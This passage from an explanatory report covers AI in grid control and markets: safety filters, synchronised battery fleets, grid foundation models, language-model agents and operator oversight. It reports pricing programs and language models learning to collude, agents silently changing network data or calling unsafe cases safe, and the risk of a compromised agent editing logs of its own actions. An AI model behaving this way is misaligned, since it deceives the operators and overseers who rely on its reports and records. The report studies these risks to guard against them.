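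When an alarm triggers an automatic intervention, false alarms become a safety problem. A detector that checks a grid every five minutes makes 105,120 checks a year. If it raises an alarm on one normal check in 1,000, it triggers about 105 unnecessary interventions a year. If a real emergency occurs once a year, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector more likely to miss the emergency. Furrer suggests having several detectors vote, which helps if they don't all make the same mistakes.

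Furrer distinguishes an outlier, which is rare but possible, from an anomaly, which is not supposed to exist. Record demand in a heatwave is an outlier, and a controller should keep operating during it. A detector trained on milder years could easily treat it as a fault.

Examples of real faults are often scarce. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) presents a detector for automatic insulin pumps that looks for snacks the patient has not reported to the pump. Only five of the 12 patients who completed the underlying study had enough data, with 55 snacks between them. Grid operators have far fewer blackouts to learn from. Furrer recommends simulated data for such cases, but this data has the same gaps as the simulators used to train grid agents.

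Furrer warns that the shell makes the system more complex, which creates new ways for it to fail and new openings for attackers. The shell's decisions may be impossible to explain, its trained models may malfunction, and people may use it unethically. He considers intervention the riskiest stage, because a wrong decision directly affects the physical world. His paper is conceptual, and he describes its two worked examples, on ships and military data networks, as illustrations. It reports no experiment, so it provides no evidence of how often a shell would prevent or cause an accident.

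The ship example also shows how a shell can reintroduce the problem of assurance. A network trained by reinforcement learning takes over from the crew to avoid a collision, and it keeps learning at sea. That network makes the final decision, which Simplex left to a part simple enough to verify. Furrer recommends that safety-critical uses rely only on explainable methods and safety-certified algorithms.

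Keeping the protective part separate from the rest also limits the added complexity, as *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum) proposes. On the street, a trained detector could be allowed to raise an alarm or hand control to the written rule, but not to set a charging rate itself.

### Falling back on a grid that can't stop

A train can make an emergency stop, but a grid controller that disconnects every customer causes the blackout it was meant to prevent. Defenders of runtime checks reply that a fallback doesn't have to stop the system. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a fixed-wing aircraft can circle and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. Zheng and colleagues, whose research agenda still builds on Simplex, add that the fallback doesn't have to do everything the advanced controller does. On a grid, the fallback could be the existing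 written rules, which might keep the power on at a higher cost.

This answers the objection only if those rules suit the emergency. An aircraft can repeat the same circle, but a grid's fallback has to keep adjusting because demand and sunshine change. A simple rule can also be unsafe, as was the one that fixed the power factor of the Spanish renewable plants.

The fallback may also take over in a state that it can't handle. In Spain, only 22 seconds passed between the disconnection of the transformer near Granada and the loss of synchronism with the rest of Europe. A monitor that detected the trouble at the start of those 22 seconds might have had nothing useful to switch to. Defenders of the approach aim to prevent the system from entering such states, which is why Simplex switches while recovery is still possible.

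Grid operators already do something similar with the N-1 rule. A filter could apply it by approving an action only if the grid would still survive the loss of any one line. For the 118-node grid with 186 lines, this would take 187 simulations per proposed action, one for the intact grid and one for each loss. Malik's shield simulated only the next step and did not test for a further loss.

Some fallback controllers are too complex to verify in advance. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) does not require that verification and instead relies on more checks while the system runs. Before accepting a new action, the software checks that the fallback can follow it with a safe sequence of actions. If the check fails, the software uses the last sequence that passed. This widens the choice of fallback, but the check still depends on the model. A fault that changes the grid can make both the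 sequence and the check wrong.

A strict filter can also remove the benefit of learning. On the street, allowing for a possible effect of 0.0025 reduced the approved action from 5 units to 2, even when the true effect was 0.001. Engineers can recover some of the lost benefit by measuring what each action does and narrowing the range of effects the filter allows for, or by recalculating which states are recoverable as conditions change. They can also train the policy with the filter in place, so it learns to choose actions the filter will accept.

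The number of vetoes does not fully measure the cost of filtering. Malik's two-level controller had 12.4 vetoes in 200 steps on the larger grid, about 6% of its actions, but the most valuable actions are often those closest to a limit. The city supplied by two 140 MW lines pays $6,600 an hour when both are full. If a filter held the learned controller to 95% of each line's limit, the city would import 266 MW instead of 280 MW and pay $7,020. If the written dispatch rule may use the full limit, the learned controller has to save more than $420 an hour elsewhere to be worth using.

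## Many learning systems on one grid or market

Controllers that each pass their own tests can still fail together. For example, a safety filter on a home battery may allow a charging rate that is harmless on its own street but can be harmful when 100,000 other filters allow it at the same moment. Controllers trained on the same data may all act at once, and each one's actions change the conditions the others were trained for. Learning systems that compete with each other can also settle into strategies that nobody specified, such as keeping prices high.

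### 100,000 batteries and one price signal

Suppose 100,000 homes each have a 5 kW battery running a copy of the same trained policy, and all receive the same electricity price. If the price drops at midnight and every battery starts charging in the same minute, demand rises by 500 MW. If the batteries were discharging just before, the change is 1,000 MW. If they instead started at evenly spaced times over an hour, they would add only about 8 MW a minute, which power stations can follow easily.

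The generators' droop response has to cover the sudden jump in demand. For example, the generators that respond on a 50 Hz grid might have a combined capacity of 7.5 GW and a droop setting of 5% each. An extra 500 MW is 6.7% of their capacity, so the frequency falls by 6.7% of 2.5 Hz (5% of 50 Hz), or about 0.17 Hz. Britain's operator normally keeps the frequency within 0.2 Hz of 50 Hz. One fleet of batteries would use up most of that margin, and two of the same size would exceed it. A test of a single battery would show only that it charged at a permitted rate when power was cheap.

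Simple timers would cause the same jump, but an operator could look up their switching time in advance. To predict when a trained policy will switch, the operator has to run it on tomorrow's prices, and a retrained version may switch at a different time.

Households that make their own decisions may differ more. Dartmouth's *How an AI Human Simulator Can Help* describes experiments in which simulated people with different personalities decided when to charge a home battery. In a simple market they behaved predictably and almost optimally, which tends to mean charging at the same time, when power is cheap. In a volatile market their choices diverged. After a simulated blackout, for example, one kept selling power for profit while another saved it for emergencies. Such differences spread out demand but make it harder to forecast. Because the households were simulated, the experiments are weak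 evidence about real ones.

The usual remedy is to make each device wait a random time before it responds. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, new home chargers in Britain have a default random delay of up to ten minutes, which can be extended to 30. The default would spread the fleet's 500 MW over ten minutes, at 50 MW a minute.

A longer delay smooths the change further but costs the owners more. If the cheap period is short and the delay is anything up to an hour, each battery loses an average of half an hour of cheap charging, or 2.5 kWh. The whole fleet loses 250 MWh a night, which costs the owners a total of £25,000 if cheap power saves 10p per kWh.

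A random delay also doesn't reduce the level that demand eventually reaches. If every battery charges for two hours and starts at a random time in the first hour, all 100,000 are charging together throughout the second hour, so the delay would not relieve an overloaded local transformer. To relieve it, somebody has to limit the total demand or give different groups of homes different prices.

Batteries can respond to the loss of a power station within a second, which is one of the main reasons to connect them, but a ten-minute delay would also waste that ability. Engineers can exempt emergency signals from the delay, but a false emergency signal would then make the whole fleet respond at once.

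### Learning from prices that the fleet itself changes

The fleet also affects the prices its policies learn from. Suppose electricity without the batteries costs £40 per MWh at 2 a.m. and £60 at 3 a.m., and every extra 100 MW of demand raises the price by £5. Each battery needs an hour to charge. A single battery saves £20 per MWh by charging at 2 a.m. instead of 3 a.m., and any test on past prices would confirm this.

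If all 100,000 batteries charge at 2 a.m., their 500 MW raises the price to £65, while the 3 a.m. price stays at £60. If every policy retrains on that night's prices, the batteries all move to 3 a.m. the next night and pay £85, while the 2 a.m. price falls back to £40. They then move back and continue to alternate, paying £75 on average. They would pay less if 450 MW charged at 2 a.m. and 50 MW at 3 a.m., when both hours would cost £62.50.

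The controllers cause this distribution shift themselves. More data from the same market does not help if every policy is still based on the assumption that its copies will repeat the previous night's schedule. Slower learning helps. If only one battery in ten had changed its schedule after the first night, 50 MW would have moved to 3 a.m. and the fleet would have reached the best arrangement immediately.

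Trading policies have the same weakness. Jiang and colleagues assumed that their fund was too small to move prices, which may be reasonable for one small fund but fails if a thousand funds run the same neural network. Developers can train several policies together in one simulator, so that each is exposed to the effects of the others. But they still have to guess which other systems will be on the real grid or market, because competitors do not usually share their models.

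### RAND's simulations of a grid with more AI operators

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to a grid as more of its operators use AI. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and has not been peer reviewed.

They adapted an existing game with two kinds of operator. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators choose how much their customers consume. Each operator's score is its own benefit, or minus its own cost, less a penalty that all of them share:

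λ × |consumption + losses − generation|

The penalty gives everyone a reason to keep the grid in balance. At each step the program picks one operator at random. Unless a communication fault has cut that operator off, it chooses a new action a with probability

Pr(a) = e^(T·u(a)) / Σ e^(T·u(b)),

where u(a) is the score that action a would earn, the sum covers every action b on the operator's menu, and T is a fixed number. This is the softmax function again. It usually picks the best action but occasionally picks a bad one.

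In the most important version, an operator with AI could choose any possible action, while one without AI could consider only actions close to its current one. One, three, six, ten or twelve operators of each kind had AI, and each case was run 50 times for 1,000 steps. The outcome measure was the total welfare of all the operators, and its best possible value was around zero.

| Operators who could choose from every action | Total welfare |
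|---|---|
| None | Settled at about −970,000 |
| One of each kind | About −15,000 on average at the end |
| Three of each kind | About −16,000 on average at the end |
| Ten or twelve of each kind | Rose fastest, but a growing number of runs then fell towards −4.5 million |
| All | Near zero in some runs, about −4.5 million in others |

Performance began to fall somewhere between three and ten AI operators of each kind. The paper is inconsistent about six, because its plot labels show the runs with six as already unstable, but one passage describes six as the stable case. It concludes that the best outcome lasted only while AI operators were a minority, though it gives the number of operators rather than a percentage of the grid.

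Tapia and colleagues attribute the fall to the wider choice of actions. A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose T·u is 7 lower for every other action than for the best one. An operator then picks a wrong action about 0.2% of the time when choosing among three, and about 8% of the time when choosing among 101. With more actions available, the wrong one can also be much further from the right one. The next operator may be unable to correct the mistake, because a generator can only partly make up for an aggregator's error, and an operator without AI can move only a little at a time. No run recovered after settling at −4.5 million.

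RAND's summary for general readers says that operators without AI struggled to understand the others' unexpected moves. The working paper says almost the opposite, that operators without AI stabilised the grid because their mistakes were small enough for others to correct.

The results are weak evidence about real grids. Nothing in the simulation learns, so "AI" here means a longer list of possible actions in a fixed formula. The researchers also tested three other advantages (acting more often, losing communication less often and choosing the best action more reliably), and none of them caused a fall. They tested each advantage separately, so an operator with the longer list still made random mistakes that a good controller might avoid. Lines in the model cannot overload, so there are no cascading failures.

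The last row of the table describes the original game, in which every operator could choose any action. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce that game's published results, so the outcome near −4.5 million may come partly from their own settings. They call their findings suggestive, and recommend human oversight and limits on how far an AI operator can move in one step. Such limits resemble the slower learning in the battery example.

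### Written trading rules that acted together

Markets have had failures of this kind for decades, involving programs that followed rules written by people. These programs mostly did what their designers intended, unlike the software at Knight Capital.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a rule that sells shares as prices fall in order to protect a minimum value. In a simple version, a fund worth $100 million with a minimum of $80 million holds three times the $20 million difference, or $60 million, in shares. If shares fall 10%, its shares are worth $54 million and the whole fund is worth $94 million. The rule now allows only $42 million in shares, so the fund sells $12 million worth. This works well for one fund, but the presidential task force that investigated the crash estimated that portfolio insurance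 covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. Sales on that scale pushed prices down and triggered further sales.

In August 2007 several funds that chose shares by statistical rules lost heavily within days, while the overall market moved little. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that one large fund sold its positions quickly, which moved prices against other funds with similar positions and made them sell too. A simple strategy of this type that they simulated lost almost 7% in three days and regained most of that on the fourth. A fund whose loss limit forced it to sell on the third day would have missed the recovery and added to the other funds' losses.

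The flash crash of 6 May 2010 took minutes. According to a joint report by two American regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one investor used a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holding grew by only about 200. Prices began to recover after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Someone who had read the program's entire rule would also have needed to know how other programs would react to it to foresee the crash.

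### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Collusion means that competitors cooperate to earn more than competition would allow, usually by keeping prices high. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Emilio Calvano and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing programs could learn to collude without being instructed to. Two programs sold competing products in a simulated market and learned by Q-learning, the method behind the first Grid Mind. In each round, both programs saw the two prices from the previous round, and each chose one of 15 prices. Each program's reward was its own profit.

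The researchers measured the result as

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit the programs earned, π_N is the profit under ordinary competition and π_M is the profit if the two sellers acted as one monopoly. If competition would earn each seller £100 and monopoly £150, a Δ of 0.8 means a profit of £140. Over a wide range of learning settings, Δ was typically between 0.7 and 0.9.

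High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to discover that a lower price would win customers. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to high prices over the next few rounds. The lower prices in those rounds usually made the original cut unprofitable. The programs learned this response, which human cartels also use to discourage cheating, without anyone programming it.

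Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found a similar effect in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their simulated market, several traders receive private information about what an asset is worth. If they all trade heavily on it, the price soon reflects the information and their profit disappears, so they earn more if they all hold back. Q-learning programs learned to hold back in two ways. In calm markets, they learned to punish heavy trading. If the price suggested that one of them had traded too heavily, they all traded heavily for a while.

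In noisy markets, the programs earned high profits because they all made the same error. Heavy trading has more variable results, and after a few unlucky losses a program rates it as bad and stops trying it. Its estimate of the profit from heavy trading then stays too low because it collects no new evidence. If every program learns this way, they all trade cautiously without any threat of punishment. In both cases, prices contained less information and the market became less liquid, so an order of a given size moved the price further. The programs did not communicate, so a competition regulator could not detect this behaviour by looking for communication between traders.

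Battery owners in an electricity market have a similar reason to hold back. They profit by buying in cheap hours and selling in expensive ones, and every megawatt-hour they move narrows the price difference. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, simulated a few battery operators using simple learning programs that knew only past prices and their own profits. The programs quickly reached results that looked like collusion. The paper showed that the cause could be too little exploration rather than a sophisticated strategy, and that a regulator who intervened during learning could bring the results closer to what was best for society.

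Electricity markets also allow a scheme that exploits the network's physics. Households could, according to Veith and colleagues, change their consumption together until the local voltage leaves its permitted band. If the operator has to buy reactive power at auction to correct the voltage, local generators could sell it and share the profit with the households. Each household's consumption would look normal, and Veith and colleagues expect such behaviour to be hard to detect or prove. Their paper describes a method for finding such schemes but does not report that any learning system has discovered one.

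The main objection to these experiments is that the results depend on the learning method and on very long training. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take about 1,370 years. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how the algorithm works and concluded that it gave no immediate reason for alarm. Ordinary Q-learning updates only its estimate for the price it charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that prices came much closer to the competitive level when the programs also worked out what other prices would have earned.

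One reply is that firms can train a program in a simulator before using it, and that even without one, a program acting every five minutes would complete 500,000 rounds in less than five years. A stronger reply is that some systems need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices in a similar simulated market. The models soon set prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected by how much.

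Real sales also provide some evidence. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad and colleagues found that where two German petrol stations competed, their profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. They inferred adoption from changes in pricing patterns and could not see what the software did, so the finding supports the concern without establishing that the programs had learned to collude. The objection is therefore right that learning does not automatically lead to collusion, but the risk is not negligible, because a firm that tests its program alone would not find out whether collusion will result.

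### What financial authorities found in 2025–26

Financial authorities have described how similar AI models could destabilise markets, but by November 2026 they had published little evidence that this had happened. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, found "still little empirical evidence that AI-driven market correlations affect market outcomes". It warned that similar models and data could nevertheless lead firms to trade in the same direction and worsen a shortage of buyers.

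The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because few authorities were looking. The Financial Stability Board's survey drew 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Only a limited number collected data on market correlations, and fewer than half collected AI data every year. The Board reported that it had no direct measure of how AI models interact and no stress-test results. It suggested substitutes, such as counting how many firms use each widely used model. This would reveal shared dependence, but two firms can use the same model for different purposes.

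The board also cites a study which found that trading volume, volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices changed during ChatGPT outages. This suggests that some investors rely on the same model, but not that they make the same trades.

After describing the risk, the Bank of England has begun to simulate it. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and said its tests would focus on herding, in which many traders make the same move. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that in June its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, warned that agents responding alike to the same prompts could amplify volatility, though she said investors were mostly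 using AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. The Bank was considering market-wide circuit breakers, which would work like the five-second pause in 2010.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee returned to the question in November. The committee thought agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent works as intended, but considered their use in systemically important functions limited so far. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services generally, so these figures do not show how much trading is done by agents.

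Officials are also concerned about collusion. In *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, warned that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of liquidity. In the United States, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr named herding and manipulation by self-learning algorithms as possible dangers. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* adds that 87% of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey cited AI as a risk to the financial system. That figure does not measure concern about correlated trading, since the worries the article lists from the survey are cyberattacks, complex financing and a fall in AI companies' earnings.

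Project Logos, which the Bank runs with the Bank for International Settlements, may provide more direct evidence. It has AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets and studies how they behave together. Its results will depend on which models, prompts and trading rules the researchers choose, as those of the collusion experiments did. To apply the results to a real market, the authorities would also need to know which models firms use there, and most authorities do not yet collect that information.

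## Language models and grid-wide models in control rooms, 2023 to 2026

Language models have traded with real money, but grid engineers have mostly used them to run studies and suggest actions. A language-model agent reads text and data, calls engineering software, and proposes or takes the next step. Researchers have also developed grid foundation models, which learn from the voltages, power flows and layouts of many networks to estimate the state of a grid in thousands of scenarios. Both kinds of model can produce plausible but wrong answers, so projects to bring them into control rooms rely heavily on a person to approve each action.

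### Estimating millions of scenarios

The 118-node test grid has 186 lines, so 17,205 pairs of lines could fail together. Checking every pair for each hour of tomorrow under 100 possible weather forecasts takes 41 million power-flow calculations. One computer taking a tenth of a second per calculation would need 48 days. A model that ran a thousand times as fast would need a little over an hour.

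The networks of Giraud and colleagues were fast enough for this, but each worked on a single grid. Developers train a foundation model on broad data so that they can adapt it to many tasks. *gridfm-datakit-v1* (2025) describes how the GridFM project trains such models for grids. The software represents a grid as a graph, in which lines connect nodes. During training it hides some values, such as the voltage at a node, and the model fills them in. Training penalises both errors in these values and any imbalance between the power entering and leaving a node. Because the model applies the same calculation at every node, it can run on a network of any size or layout.

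Engineers can use the trained model as it is on a new network, or first train it further (fine-tune it) on solved cases from that network. According to *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review, the first version of GridFM handled only power flow. *GridSFM* (2026) describes a different model, with 15 million parameters, trained on more than 50 network layouts. This model outputs the generators' power and voltage settings, so it imitates optimal power flow.

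*GENCO* (2026) compares the GridFM project's GENCO model with a model from Hydro-Québec's research institute, both trained on 200,000 synthetic samples of a Québec network. It reports that GENCO's errors in active power balance were about 2.5 times smaller than those of the linear DC approximation, and that the Hydro-Québec model's errors were larger than those of the DC approximation. Even a model trained on one specific network can therefore do worse than a calculation that needs no training.

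### What happens outside the training conditions

In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (2026), Jolotia and Pareek tested GENCO, GridSFM and a third model, LUMINA, independently of the models' developers. They changed the lines in grids the models had been trained on, raised the load and tried new grids. The table compares the models' errors with those of the DC approximation.

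| Model and change | Error under familiar conditions | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GENCO, 12 lines made ten times as long | 7.6 times smaller | More than twice as large |
| LUMINA, 12 lines made six times as long | 5 times smaller | 1.8 times as large |
| LUMINA, load raised to the most the grid can supply | 2.5 times smaller | 16 times as large |
| LUMINA, a grid it had not trained on | 5 times smaller | 17 times as large |

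Adding a line caused larger errors than removing one. The error of fine-tuned GENCO rose up to 5.5-fold after removals and up to 20-fold after an addition, though it stayed below that of the DC approximation. Jolotia and Pareek suggest this is because the training data contain outages but no new lines. If two identical lines join two nodes and each has a susceptance, which measures how readily it carries power, of 10, the total is 20 with both in service and 10 with one out. A third line raises the total to 30, which is outside the range in the training data. More data of the same kind did not solve this, as GENCO's error on the changed grids stopped improving at 10,000 solved cases, although its developers trained versions on up to 250,000.

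A grid-wide measure such as cost can hide a local failure. When Jolotia and Pareek added a short, heavily loaded line to a 2,000-node grid, the cost of GridSFM's settings stayed within 1.1% of the correct cost. But the three nearest generators would have exceeded their reactive-power limits by an average of 482% of their range, up from 23% before the change.

The models also failed without warning. LUMINA does not take the electrical properties of lines as input, so its output stayed the same however long the lines became. Engineers can check a model's output without knowing the correct answer by measuring how far it violates the power-balance equations, but this check gave no warning for LUMINA, whose imbalance was 136 MW at every line length.

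GridSFM still produced settings at 10% above the highest load for which any solution existed. A power-flow solver converged on 60% of those settings, so a check for convergence alone would have passed them. Checking the generators' reactive-power limits would have revealed large violations.

A safer use is to give the model's answer to a conventional solver as a starting point. The solver then either reaches a solution or reports that it failed, so a bad estimate wastes time but does not become the final answer. Engineers could also use a model to screen scenarios and run exact calculations only on those it rates most dangerous. But if one in 10,000 of the 41 million cases above is dangerous and the model wrongly clears 2% of those, about 80 dangerous cases never reach the solver.

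### One request to a language-model agent

A language model can leave the physics to existing software. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives an example from GridDebugAgent, which uses GPT-4o. An operator asks what would happen if a certain line failed and how to correct any problem.

In the tutorial's example, the agent saves a copy of a simulated network, disconnects line 2, runs a power flow and checks whether every voltage is between 0.95 and 1.05. The voltage is too high at two nodes. The agent then sets the voltage of two generators to 1.05, repeats the calculation and finds no violations. The table lists some errors that could occur at each step of such a request.

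| Step | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Reading the request | The software may number lines from zero, so "line 2" could be the third line on the operator's list |
| Loading the network | The copy may be out of date, or the agent may change it |
| Choosing the checks | The agent may check voltages but not line loads, or ignore the next fault |
| Running the calculation | The result may be correct for the wrong line |
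| Proposing settings | A generator at 1.05 is exactly on the limit, with no margin |
| Reporting | An operator may take "no violations" to cover limits that the agent never checked |

Only some of the errors that language models make in grid studies would cause the software to report a fault. *PFAgent* (2026) notes that general-purpose models "silently alter network specifications" even when they write code for simple power-flow studies. Shamseldein's *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes a language-model agent unrelated to the voltage controller in Jiangsu. The agent extracted the details of requests correctly in all 50 test scenarios, but it chose tools with only 84% accuracy. The tested system already included software that forces certain requests to a particular tool and checks the numbers in the reply against the simulation results.

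In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) call a conclusion "false-safe" when an agent declares an unsafe case secure without a supporting calculation. In their test, an agent looks for the most dangerous pairs of line failures on a 39-node grid. Of the 1,035 pairs, 52 count as dangerous. The agent can run an exact check on 80 pairs and then report 20.

An agent that chose its 80 checks at random would find about four dangerous pairs, so it has to use quicker estimates to decide where to look. Agents are scored on their evidence as well as their answers. If an agent reports 15 of the 20 worst pairs but checked only ten of those 15, it scores 75% for its answer and 50% for its evidence.

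The false-safe rate in this test is useful for comparing agents but not for deciding whether one is safe enough. A dangerous pair counts as missed unless the agent both checked and reported it. With 52 dangerous pairs and room for only 20 in the report, even a perfect agent would be counted as missing 62% of them. The test also uses the DC approximation, so it can't detect voltage problems like those in Spain.

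### What was in use by late 2026

In July 2026 the US Energy Department announced 278 research projects under its Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science, including several on grid operation. One award went to EPRI for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local networks. Siemens Energy leads another, in which AI will suggest ways to relieve overloaded lines by switching equipment, as in the French competitions. According to Power Magazine, nearly all the awards fund a first phase, which tests whether an approach works. Siemens Energy's first phase is due to produce a prototype.

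The largest claims for speed come from the laboratories that develop the models. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory told the Genesis summit that grid foundation models could be up to a thousand times as fast as current methods, and could cut the studies required before a data centre can connect from months or years to minutes. In November, Duane Verner of Argonne National Laboratory, describing demonstration projects, said a new model had run calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026). Neither report gives the models' error rates.

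Faster calculation shortens only the part of a study spent on calculation. If a connection study lasts 26 weeks and the simulations take four of them, making the simulations a thousand times faster still leaves 22 weeks of collecting data, reviewing results and negotiating.

Other projects are testing tools outside live operation. AZoM reports that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory will work with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to develop and test AI systems in the laboratory's operations centre. They plan to use neuro-symbolic AI, which combines trained models with explicit knowledge, in this case the physics of the grid. The systems are intended to help operators decide, for example, where to shut off power during a wildfire.

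ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning, according to *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026). The work covers plants and customers that have yet to connect, so an error could lead to a bad investment or a wrong connection limit but would not directly switch any equipment. In Britain, Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) discusses a pilot of generative AI that would organise old equipment records and fill gaps in them, partly with synthetic data. That pilot is also outside the control room, but the synthetic data could still cause harm if an engineer later put it into a network model.

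*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator. GridOptions uses optimisation to search for a varied set of good actions, and operators choose among them. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) lists demand forecasting and maintenance priorities as current uses of AI at utilities.

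None of these accounts describes a language model or a grid foundation model that operates live equipment without a person's approval. Siemens Energy says operators will review each recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the Pacific Northwest researchers also expect a person to make the decision. GridDebugAgent changes settings by itself, but only in a simulated network.

### Approval by a person

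An operator's approval is only useful if there is time to judge the recommendation. An operator may have several minutes to deal with a moderately overloaded line, but would have had only 22 seconds in the Iberian cascade. AZoM reports that a data centre's demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds, and Pacific Northwest researcher Todd Hay says that people can't work at that speed.

The EE Power opinion article *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove* proposes that every action that changes the grid should trace back to a human decision or to a protocol that people approved. An approved protocol allows fast automatic action, just as a relay can act on settings that engineers approved in advance. But if the protocol is to carry out whatever a trained model chooses, people have not approved any particular action, and engineers still need evidence about the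 model.

Even with enough time, operators may accept a recommendation because a computer made it, a tendency called automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. People who had the aid missed events when it failed to alert them. They also followed its wrong advice when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The participants were not grid operators, but monitoring instruments and responding to warnings is similar work.

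Rare errors make such behaviour hard to notice. Suppose an operator reviews 40 recommendations in a shift and one in 200 is dangerous, so that a dangerous one appears about once in five shifts. If the operator rejects half of these, he or she approves one about every ten shifts, while more than 99% of approvals are correct. A utility that judged its operators by how often they made the right decision would hardly see the problem. To measure it, the utility would have to insert known bad recommendations during simulator training and count how many the operators accepted.

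Language models can also give convincing explanations for wrong answers. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) points out that a person skimming the explanation, or another language model judging it, cannot see violations of network physics. These appear only when someone recalculates the proposed solution. Operators should therefore see the results of an independent power-flow calculation next to each recommendation, and the agent should not be able to choose which limits that calculation checks.

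To counter automation bias, GridOptions shows evidence for and against several options, so the operator has to compare them and can't simply accept or reject one. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this to reduce both excessive trust and excessive suspicion. Comparing options takes longer, so the approach suits planning for the next few hours better than emergencies.

The same researchers belong to AI4REALNET, a European project on AI assistants for electricity, rail and air traffic. It started in October 2023 and is due to end in March 2027. It has a budget of about €4 million, and its partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT. Its grid assistant suggests actions in the Grid2Op simulator, and a separate program is meant to predict when the agent that generates those suggestions is likely to fail. These predictions could help an operator decide which suggestions need the most attention.

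Bessa's early 2026 project presentation, *AINETUS*, reports that the team had tested the software components and planned to integrate them at RTE in April. It does not give the number of participating operators or any measurements of their decisions, so it does not show that the assistant helps them. A convincing trial would compare operators with and without the assistant on the same cases, including some where the assistant was wrong.

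Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Suppose operators used to work out ten switching plans a week by hand, and an assistant now handles nine of them. After a few years, they have had a tenth of the practice they would have had without it. If the assistant then fails in an emergency, they have to handle the hardest cases with little recent practice. In September 2026, New York regulators warned of a "growing dependency" on AI at utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

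Utilities can require operators to work without the assistant on some shifts or in a simulator. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also propose interfaces that have operators contribute to the solution, or that show them patterns in their own decisions, so that they keep learning while they use the tool. These measures take up some of the time that the assistant was meant to save.

### Finding out afterwards what the system did

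Wilden quotes an expert who said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, not a survey result, but it describes a serious gap. Missing data already hampered the Iberian investigation, even though the relays followed written rules. With a language-model agent, investigators would also need the text it received, the model version and the result of every tool call.

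In the test by Mylonas and colleagues, a program between the language model and the engineering software logs each command, its inputs and its result, along with the final report. It also records invalid commands and corrections to badly formatted ones. In a control room, the log would also need to include what appeared on the operator's screen and whether the operator changed the recommendation.

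Investigators can use such a log to establish what the agent read and did, but not fully why. A language model's explanation is more output from the same model, and may not describe the calculation that produced the recommendation. Investigators could rerun the model with small changes to its input, such as removing one alarm message, to find out which information affected the answer. This test requires the same version of the model. If an outside company hosts the model and has replaced it since the incident, the utility may be unable to run the test.

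An opinion article in Utility Dive recommends that utilities ask vendors, before signing a contract, whether they can produce a complete record of any decision from the past three years. The utility should also keep the log where the agent can't edit it. Otherwise a faulty or compromised agent could change the evidence of its own actions.

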